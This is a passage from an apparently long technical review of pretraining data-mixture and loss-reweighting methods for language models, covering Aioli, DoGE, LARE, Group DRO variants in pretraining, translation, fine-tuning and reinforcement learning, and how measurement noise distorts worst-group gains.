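All of these runs were very short. With two or three domains, each model trained on about 82 million tokens, or half a token per parameter. With seven domains, each trained on about four tokens per parameter, while the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on more than 170.

Chen, Hu and colleagues repeated two of the settings with models of 1.4 billion parameters. Aioli again beat the uniform mixture, by 0.28 and 0.40 points, and DoGE was again worse, by 0.55 and 0.92. But with a uniform mixture, the larger models' perplexity was only 4% and 1% lower than the smaller ones', so the runs were too short for the extra parameters to make much difference. The results are evidence about the start of training at two model sizes, but provide little evidence about a run of trillions of tokens.

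Some evidence suggests that the method would become less accurate later in training. The linear rule explained about 95% of the variation in loss in the main experiments, but only about 82% when training started from a 160-million-parameter model halfway through its pretraining.

Models with lower perplexity did not do better on downstream tests either. Across eight tests, the model trained with the log-linear law's mixture had the highest average accuracy, 33.3%, despite having the highest perplexity. Aioli averaged 31.1% and the uniform mixture 30.5%. Most of the spread comes from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, where scores ranged from 39% to 61%. Without BoolQ, all seven methods average between 29.1% and 29.8%. The models were too weak for these tests to show which mixture was best.

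The gains were much larger when the target was not one of the training domains. When models were trained on arXiv papers, books and GitHub and evaluated on StackExchange, the uniform mixture had a perplexity of 39.6. DoGE lowered it by 7.6 points with one extra training run, and Aioli lowered it by 4.0 points with none. A uniform mixture is a strong baseline when every training domain counts equally in the evaluation, but there is no particular reason to choose it when the target is something else.

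### Changing the loss weights instead of the text

All the methods above change how much text the model reads from each domain. In October 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues proposed keeping the text fixed and changing the loss weights instead. This method raised both the GSM8K and MMLU scores in the experiment from the first section.

They also proved that resampling cannot fully replace such adjustments in a simple case. Two linear regression problems share a model, but their inputs have no directions in common, so training on one never affects the other. Each batch has B examples, of which a share pⱼ comes from domain j. A domain's loss weight acts as its own learning rate ηⱼ, whereas resampling changes the shares but uses one learning rate for both domains. The proof has three steps:

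1. The final loss on domain j depends only on its share pⱼ and its learning rate ηⱼ.
2. At a given average step size a = pⱼηⱼ, the noise in the updates is proportional to a²/(B·pⱼ), so a larger share means less noise. The lowest loss that any learning rate can achieve therefore falls as pⱼ rises.
3. Fix a mixture and give each domain its best learning rate. Any other mixture reduces one domain's share, and that domain then ends with a higher loss whatever the learning rate.

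Resampling therefore cannot match the reweighted result on both domains at once. The proof does not show that reweighting is always better, since another mixture can still do better on one of the domains. It also compares two tuned learning rates with one, and ignores transfer between domains, which is often important in language models.

Trying many loss weights would require many training runs, so Li, Zhang and colleagues developed a rule called LARE that sets them during training:

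wᵢ = ℓᵢ^(−1/2) / Σⱼ πⱼ · ℓⱼ^(−1/2)

In this formula, wᵢ is the loss weight of domain i, ℓᵢ is a running average of its loss, and πⱼ is domain j's share of the tokens that count towards the loss. The denominator keeps the average weight at one. If knowledge text has a loss of 2.5 and 90% of the tokens, and mathematics has a loss of 0.4 and the other 10%, the weight is 0.87 for knowledge text and 2.17 for mathematics.

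The square root comes from a proof that, in a simplified classification problem with some wrong labels, the typical size of the gradient noise grows with the square root of the lowest attainable loss. The rule gives more weight to domains with low loss, the opposite of a worst-group objective based on raw loss. It would reduce the weight of a domain the model performs badly on, as well as one that is merely hard to predict.

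The largest experiment trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 240 billion tokens, of which 87.5% were knowledge text and the rest equal parts mathematics and code.

| Test | Equal loss weights | LARE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 34.13 | 34.96 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29.72 | 46.78 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 15.80 | 24.80 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 17.68 | 24.39 |
| MBPP (programming) | 9.80 | 15.40 |

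The average gain was 7.8 points, compared with 5.9 after 120 billion tokens. Each result comes from a single run, but the gains in mathematics are too large and consistent to be noise.

But the mixture contained little mathematics, and plain resampling could have achieved much of the gain. The next table shows MMLU and GSM8K scores after training on 30 billion tokens with the Muon optimiser.

| Knowledge : mathematics | Equal loss weights | LARE |
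|---|---|---|
| 7:1 | 31.40 / 27.67 | 32.24 / 39.80 |
| 3:1 | 32.16 / 43.67 | 32.05 / 55.19 |
| 1:1 | 31.67 / 59.89 | 31.15 / 65.13 |

Without LARE, changing the data ratio from 7:1 to 1:1 raised both MMLU and GSM8K. GSM8K rose by 32 points, far more than LARE added at 7:1. LARE still helped at 3:1, where it raised GSM8K by 11.5 points and lowered MMLU by 0.1. At 1:1, it raised GSM8K by less and lowered MMLU by more.

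Reweighting makes most sense when a valuable domain is too small to sample more often, because raising the domain's loss weight needs no additional text. The mathematics collection in these experiments had 17.2 billion tokens, so a 240-billion-token run with equal parts knowledge and mathematics would go through it about seven times.

### When the added complexity pays

Planned stages are the easiest form of dynamic mixing to justify because the weights change only a few times, at known points, and a developer can compare several late stages by starting each from the same checkpoint. A late stage is most useful when the developer has a limited amount of excellent text and a clear idea of which abilities it should improve. The developer should then test the abilities the model already had, since one of them can decline even while the average score rises.

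Automatic updates are worth trying when the existing weights are probably poor, for example because the search used very short runs, or when the target differs from the training domains. If a good search has already produced a mixture, automatic updates may improve perplexity by only around 1% or not at all, and they add settings to tune. On arXiv papers and StackExchange, Aioli's gain ranged from 0.003 to 0.28 points depending on how much of each round it spent on measurement. In the earlier comparison of nine mixtures, ODM ranked behind UniMax.

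The update rules in Chen, Hu and colleagues' framework also don't limit how often data is repeated. In a long training run, they could keep raising the weight of a small domain until the model had trained on it dozens of times, so a developer would have to add a cap.

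## Measured effects of worst-group training on average and tail performance

Few experiments with language models report both how much a worst-group method improves tail performance and how much it reduces average performance. Those that come closest cover three stages of development: training from scratch, with languages or text sources as the groups; fine-tuning on a labelled task; and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Only the experiments that train from scratch give direct evidence about pretraining proportions.

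### What a fair test requires

Average and worst-group losses should be measured on the same trained models, because a better mixture can lower the loss on every group, as DoReMi's mixture did on The Pile.

A worst-group method should be compared with a mixture tuned for average performance with about as much effort. A default mixture may be so poor that almost any change improves on it. DoReMi, for example, beat The Pile's default weights, but in later comparisons it did worse than UniMax and sometimes worse than a uniform mixture.

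Researchers should repeat training with different random seeds, because the worst group's result varies more between runs than the average does. They should also fix the groups and the measure of loss before they see any results. Otherwise they can choose the grouping, or choose between raw and excess loss, to favour their method.

### The record in image and text classifiers

Worst-group training became popular through classification. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2018), Hu and colleagues explained why the method needs groups. If an adversary can shift weight between individual examples, up to some limit, and error is the share of examples misclassified, the adversary moves weight onto the misclassified examples. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error then also has the lowest worst-case error, so robust training does not improve on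 ordinary training.

Group DRO restricts the adversary to whole groups. Sagawa and colleagues used it to make large gains in worst-group accuracy, but only with strong regularisation. Many of their groups were exceptions to a shortcut. For example, a classifier that relies on the background gets waterbirds photographed on land wrong. Idrissi and colleagues later found, in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022), that training on equal amounts of data from each group did about as well as Group DRO. Rolf and colleagues saw little benefit from Group DRO once the data had good proportions.

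For language models, the equivalent of simple balancing is a uniform or temperature-based mixture. The complexity of a worst-group method is justified only if it outperforms such a mixture.

### Worst-language objectives in pretraining

The most informative pretraining experiment is in *Balancing Average and Worst-case Accuracy in Multitask Learning* (2021). Michel, Ruder and Yogatama trained language models on 39 languages from mC4, each for about 39 billion tokens, but do not give the number of parameters. The baselines were natural proportions, a uniform mixture and temperature sampling with T = 3.33.

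Performance on each language was measured by the model's perplexity and by how far that perplexity exceeded that of a model trained only on that language. The second measure is a form of excess loss.

| Method | Average perplexity | Highest perplexity | Average excess | Highest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 48.7 | 135.5 | 358% | 1,171% |
| Temperature, T = 3.33 | 24.0 | 41.2 | 131% | 214% |
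| Uniform | 23.9 | 48.7 | 128% | 198% |
| Group DRO on raw loss | 24.5 | 35.1 | 143% | 287% |
| Group DRO on excess loss | 23.9 | 50.7 | 127% | 169% |
| Lookahead DRO | 23.6 | 55.5 | 126% | 192% |

In the first two columns, group DRO on raw loss lowered the highest perplexity by 15% compared with temperature sampling and raised the average by 2%. In the last column, it did worse than every method except natural proportions, because it concentrated weight on languages that are hard to predict and gave too little to others. One of the neglected languages ended up with nearly four times the perplexity of its single-language model.

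In an experiment by Michel and colleagues, group DRO on excess loss lowered the highest excess from 198% to 169% without harming the average. This is the best evidence that a worst-group objective can improve pretraining proportions. The uniform mixture used for comparison was reasonably strong, with the lowest average of the three mixtures they tried. But estimating the baseline losses took 39 additional models, one for each language. They report no repeated runs, so the one-point difference in average excess means little. The drop in the highest excess, equivalent to about 0.1 nats per token, is more likely to be real.

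Their own method, Lookahead DRO, tries to avoid both the extra models and the fixation on one difficult language. It predicts the loss on language i after a small training step of size λ on language j as

Lᵢⱼ = ℓᵢ − λ · ∇ℓᵢ · ∇ℓⱼ

where ℓᵢ is the current loss and the product of the gradients measures how much training on j helps i. It then looks for the training weights that make the largest predicted loss as small as possible, and among equally good weights it takes the most even ones. If the languages have no effect on one another, this amounts to ordinary Group DRO. If the language with the highest loss has stopped improving, its gradient is zero and no weights can lower its loss, so the method trains on all languages equally. Group DRO would keep raising that language's weight.

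Calculating a gradient for every language takes a lot of compute, so the method updates the products only every 100 or 1,000 steps. It reached the lowest average on both measures, but its highest excess was only slightly below the uniform mixture's, and its highest raw perplexity was worse.

### Translation between several languages

In translation, the groups are pairs of languages. Zhou, Levy and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation*, found that Group DRO usually sacrificed too much overall performance, and they traced this to the objective. Consider two models with these losses on three groups:

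- model A: 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1
- model B: 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0

Group DRO ranks B above A, although almost any developer would choose A. They therefore limited how far the adversary's weights can move from the natural proportions p, using the chi-squared divergence:

½ · Σᵢ pᵢ · (qᵢ/pᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ

As long as no weight reaches zero, the worst case within this limit equals

average loss + √(2ρ) · standard deviation of the group losses

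with both terms weighted by p. The objective is therefore the ordinary average plus a penalty for uneven performance. With equal shares and ρ = 0.1, model A scores 0.64 and model B scores 1.0.

Their method also computes the worst allowed weights after each pass through the data, instead of adjusting the weights at every step, and resamples the text for the next pass to match.

The main comparison used about 5 million sentence pairs linking English with German, French, Tamil and Turkish, and a small Transformer with six encoder layers and six decoder layers. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations. Higher scores are better. Tamil had the lowest score in every run.

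| Method | Into English, average | Into English, Tamil | From English, average | From English, Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, T = 5 | 24.76 | 16.31 | 20.29 | 10.04 |
| Temperature, T = 100 (nearly uniform) | 24.43 | 15.80 | 20.13 | 10.41 |
| Group DRO | 23.38 | 15.78 | 19.01 | 10.29 |
| Topic CVaR's objective | 23.97 | 15.94 | 19.82 | 9.68 |
| Chi-squared limit, updates at every step | 24.57 | 16.07 | 19.99 | 9.87 |
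| Chi-squared limit, resampling after each pass | 25.06 | 16.48 | 20.72 | 10.73 |

For translation into English, Group DRO scored lower than the better temperature baseline both on average and on Tamil. For translation from English, it gained a quarter of a point on Tamil but lost 1.3 points on average. Only the full method of Zhou and colleagues improved both scores in both directions, by less than a point each time. The same objective with step-by-step updates scored lower than temperature sampling, so the way the weights were updated mattered as much as the objective.

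The choice of baseline loss also mattered. For translation from English into eight languages of the TED talks corpus, the method averaged 22.2 BLEU when it subtracted the losses of a model trained with natural proportions, against 21.5 for that model. When it subtracted the losses of a model trained with nearly uniform proportions, the average fell to 21.4. This second model had memorised the few thousand sentences for the smallest languages, so its losses on them were unrealistically low. These languages therefore seemed to have a large excess loss, and the method gave them too much weight.

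These models were trained from scratch, and the method changed their training data, so the results are more direct evidence about data proportions than fine-tuning experiments are. But the main models' training covered about 20 billion tokens and repeated each sentence pair dozens of times, whereas language model training uses most of its text only once.

### Reweighting individual texts by their loss

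The adversary can also act on single texts instead of domains, which is risky because the texts with the highest loss are often garbled. Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*, use a cautious version that mainly reduces the weight of easy texts. Their method, LinUpper, rescales the losses in each batch to a number h between −1 and 1 and computes

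s = min(h + 1, 1), with a weight proportional to exp(s/r)

Every text in the upper half of the range gets the same weight, so an outlier cannot dominate. With r = 1, these texts count 2.7 times as much as the easiest text in the batch. The value of r starts high, so the weights are nearly equal at first, and falls during training.

A theorem for convex losses supports the approach. Giving less weight to examples whose loss is already near its minimum tightens a bound on the average loss, provided that no example gets more than twice the weight it would have under equal weighting. The proof assumes that one model can minimise the loss on every example at once, which is unrealistic for a language model with limited capacity.

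LinUpper lowered the average loss from 3.13 to 3.10 in a 300-million-parameter model trained with equal sampling from the seven domains of SlimPajama. Loss fell from 4.27 to 4.20 on C4, which had the highest loss, but rose from 1.66 to 1.72 on GitHub, which had the lowest. The pattern was the same in the smaller models. These are raw losses, and without an estimate of the lowest achievable loss on each domain, it is impossible to tell whether C4 had the most room for improvement.

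A variant that also reduced the weight of the hardest texts raised the average loss to 3.19. Larger models trained on a single web corpus gained 1.0 points over 19 tests at 1.4 billion parameters and 1.35 points at 7 billion, but Sow and colleagues do not report these models' losses by domain. LinUpper has no worst-group objective, so its gains provide little evidence about whether such an objective is worthwhile.

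LARE, a rule from Li, Zhang and colleagues that gives less weight to domains with high loss, also improved average test scores, so high loss alone is evidently a poor guide to which text should get more weight. In a test with seven times as much knowledge text as mathematics, LARE's weights for knowledge and mathematics settled near 1:2 and 1:3, and it performed about as well as a fixed 1:2 weighting.

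### Fine-tuning with STaR-DRO and RobustDebias

Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and usually makes several passes over a small dataset. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to label sentences in messages between patients and clinicians. They trained on 448 messages and used the nine main labels as the groups.

STaR-DRO smooths each group's loss over time, so that one unusual batch has little effect, and then raises the weight of groups that remain difficult. If the adversary gives group g a weight q_g out of G groups, the loss on that group is multiplied by

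1 + (U − 1) · e^γ, where e = (G · q_g − 1) / (G − 1), or 0 if that is negative

The constant U is the largest possible multiplier, and γ controls how quickly the multiplier rises. Even if the adversary concentrates entirely on one of nine equally common groups, the other eight keep 44% of the total weight when U = 10, whereas Group DRO would give them none.

The next table gives F1 scores for the main labels. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds.

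| Llama model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 77.86 | 75.91 | 77.78 |
| 3 billion | 78.85 | 76.74 | 79.98 |
| 8 billion | 78.61 | 76.94 | 79.77 |
| 70 billion | 79.24 | 80.02 | 81.47 |

STaR-DRO improved the score for the three larger models. The paper reports an improvement at all four sizes, but its figures show a tiny decline at one billion parameters. Ordinary Group DRO helped only the largest model.

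Fodeh and colleagues report tail performance as validation loss instead of F1 score. STaR-DRO lowered this loss in 70 of 72 combinations of model and group. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the largest reduction, from 0.496 to 0.247, was on the second most common label, so the method did not mainly help rare groups. With ordinary fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model had a lower average loss on rare labels (0.313) than on common ones (0.358).

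At 3 billion parameters, Group DRO reduced the average group loss from 0.328 to 0.301 but made the labels worse, lowering F1 by 2.1 points. The loss covers every output token, including brackets and other formatting, whereas F1 changes only if the model picks a different label.

The experiment again links worst-group training to regularisation. Increasing weight decay tenfold lowered the loss in all nine groups and narrowed the range of losses across groups from 0.12 to about 0.08. The paper describes this as roughly halving the range, but the reduction is closer to a third.

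In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) use a worst-group objective to reduce social stereotypes, such as the association of doctors with men. They fine-tune BERT-family models, which fill in missing words, and group sentences by whether they involve gender, religion or another demographic category. Their method combines two existing ideas, training on the largest losses within groups and using a small additional network to find groups that the labels miss. They report a significant reduction in bias with little effect on performance. However, bias is different from worst-group loss, because a model can predict sentences about women and men equally well and still associate doctors with men if the text contains that association.

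### Difficulty levels in reinforcement learning

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group mathematics problems by their current difficulty for the model, measured by how often at least one of eight recent attempts succeeded. They move each problem to another group as the model improves. Their method builds on GRPO, a standard algorithm that makes several attempts at each problem and reinforces the ones that score above that problem's average.

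Prompt-GDRO and Rollout-GDRO were tested separately. Prompt-GDRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss. Rollout-GDRO keeps an average of four attempts per problem but makes more attempts at problems in some groups than in others. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem, whatever its weight. For a problem the model solves 5% of the time, going from four attempts to eight raises the chance of at least one success from 19% to 34%.

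To reduce noise in the updates, they derived a rule that sets the number of attempts in proportion to the square root of a group's variance. Suppose two groups are equally common and one has nine times the variance of the other. If the average is four attempts, the higher-variance group gets six and the other gets two.

The next table shows the percentage of test problems that the models solved in at least one of eight attempts.

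| Qwen3 base model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Both methods raised the average at every size, but these scores come from each run's best checkpoint, which tends to inflate the results of all three methods. The gains did not go mainly to the hardest tests. At 1.7 billion parameters, Prompt-GDRO raised accuracy by 12.6 points on MATH 500 and by 1.5 points on the much harder AIME competition problems.

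Panaganti and colleagues report worst-group results only for a smaller study on the MATH dataset. Worst-group accuracy was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler form of Group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. They do not report average accuracy alongside these figures. The groups used in the main training runs would be unsuitable for evaluation because a problem leaves the hardest group as soon as the model starts to solve it.

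### Where both measures improved and where they did not

The following table sorts the comparisons by outcome. For translation, the two figures are for translation into and from English.

| Outcome and method | Stage and model size | Groups | Baseline | Change in average | Change in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Both improved* | | | | | |
| Group DRO on excess loss | Pretraining, size not given | 39 languages | Uniform | Excess perplexity 128% → 127% | 198% → 169% |
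| Chi-squared limit | Translation from scratch, small Transformer | 4 languages | T = 5 | +0.30 and +0.43 BLEU | +0.17 and +0.69 BLEU |
| LinUpper | Pretraining, 300M | 7 domains, for evaluation only | Equal weights | Loss −0.03 | Loss −0.07 |
| STaR-DRO | Fine-tuning, 3B to 70B | 9 labels | Ordinary fine-tuning | F1 +1.1 to +2.2 | Lower group losses, no worst-group F1 |
| *Tail gained, average lost* | | | | | |
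| Group DRO on raw loss | Pretraining, size not given | 39 languages | T = 3.33 | Perplexity 24.0 → 24.5 | 41.2 → 35.1 |
| Group DRO, from English | Translation from scratch, small Transformer | 4 languages | T = 5 | −1.28 BLEU | +0.25 BLEU |
| *Both lost* | | | | | |
| Group DRO, into English | Translation from scratch, small Transformer | 4 languages | T = 5 | −1.38 BLEU | −0.53 BLEU |
| *Neither moved* | | | | | |
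| Group DRO and Lookahead DRO | Image classification, larger network | 20 tasks | Equal weights | No consistent difference | No consistent difference |

The methods that improved both average and tail performance either subtracted a baseline loss or limited how much weight one group could receive, and the chi-squared method did both. When plain Group DRO improved tail performance, it usually worsened the average. The evidence about pretraining proportions comes from one experiment with languages and, less directly, one in translation, both from 2021. None of the experiments covered here tested a worst-group objective on sources or topics in a large modern run. Cao and colleagues trained a language model with a worst-group update but reported only its average accuracy.

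### How noise distorts worst-group gains

If ten domains have the same true loss and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest measured loss will be about 0.015 too high on average. If a researcher singles out that domain and trains again on the same mixture, its measured loss will typically fall by about 0.015, even though its true loss has not changed.

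Comparing the highest loss before and after, whichever domain it belongs to, avoids this error but can introduce the opposite one. Suppose one domain is clearly the worst under the old mixture, and a new mixture lowers its loss by 0.02, to the same level as the other nine. The measured maximum is correct on average for the old mixture but 0.015 too high for the new one, so the gain appears to be only 0.005. The more a method equalises the groups' losses, the more this comparison understates its gain.

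*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, November 2026) measured these effects on real data. Marchenko and Somov searched for prompts that would make an existing model, Gemma 3 12B, classify text more accurately for its worst group. They did not train any models, but the statistical problem is the same as in choosing a mixture, because they tried many candidates and judged the best one by its worst group.

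To find out how large a gain chance alone would produce, they resampled the test examples 4,000 times and shifted every prompt's results so that no prompt was truly better than the starting one. They recorded the largest apparent gain in each resample. The gains in the table are in percentage points.

| | CivilComments (toxic comments) | MultiNLI (contradictions) | Toxic comments in several languages |
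|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 8 identities | 10 genres | 6 languages |
| Prompts compared | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best worst-group gain | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Average best gain by chance | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Gain that chance exceeds 5% of the time | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Only the MultiNLI gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than the best of 36 prompts with no real effect would gain on average.

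In the multilingual data, the change in worst-group accuracy understated a real improvement. One prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, the worst language at the start, by 6.1 points. German fell slightly, within the range of chance, and became the new worst language, so the worst-group gain was only 2.4 points and not statistically significant. Marchenko and Somov therefore recommend reporting the gain on the initially worst group as well. They had named Amharic as the likely worst language before collecting the data, which reduces the risk of choosing a group that scored lowest only by chance.

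The number of groups also matters. Dividing the same MultiNLI examples into ten random groups reduced the number of prompts with a significant gain from 17 out of 22 to none. The prompts and their answers were the same, but each group had only a tenth of the examples, which makes a measurement about three times as noisy.

Four prompts still significantly improved performance on the initially worst group. None of these gains held on two other models, and two of the prompts made the worst group significantly worse on at least one of those models. A mixture chosen for a proxy's worst domain might fail on a larger model in the same way, though this study does not show how often.

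For pretraining mixtures, test data is usually plentiful, so more of the noise probably comes from the training run itself. A developer who tries 20 mixtures on small proxy models could also train the baseline mixture with 20 random seeds. If the best candidate's worst-domain loss is no lower than the lowest worst-domain loss among the baseline runs, the apparent gain could be luck.

### Whether larger models narrow the gaps on their own

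In the image experiment by Michel and colleagues, Lookahead DRO gave a better combination of average and worst-task accuracy than equal weights when the network was small, but the differences between methods disappeared with a larger network. They concluded that the method helps mainly when the model's capacity is too small for its tasks. This suggests that larger models can close the gaps between groups without reweighting, which would make worst-group training matter less over time. However, web text probably contains far more to learn than 20 small image tasks do.

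When Sow and colleagues trained language models with equal weights, increasing model size from 120 to 300 million parameters lowered the average loss by 0.19. The gap in loss between C4 and GitHub hardly changed, falling from 2.63 to 2.61. Much of that gap probably reflects a difference in how predictable the two kinds of text are, so the excess losses could still have converged.

In reinforcement learning, whether the gap between benchmarks widens with model size depends on how one measures it. With ordinary GRPO training, accuracy on MATH 500 rose from 50.6% at 1.7 billion parameters to 73.5% at 8 billion, while accuracy on AIME rose from 5.4% to 14.4%. The difference between the two benchmarks grew from 45 to 59 percentage points, but the ratio fell from about nine to five.

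A larger model can also do worse on a small group if training repeats that group's text, as happened with Yoruba in the UniMax experiments, where the largest model overfitted most. None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would train models of several sizes on the same mixture, with little repetition, and compare each domain's excess loss.
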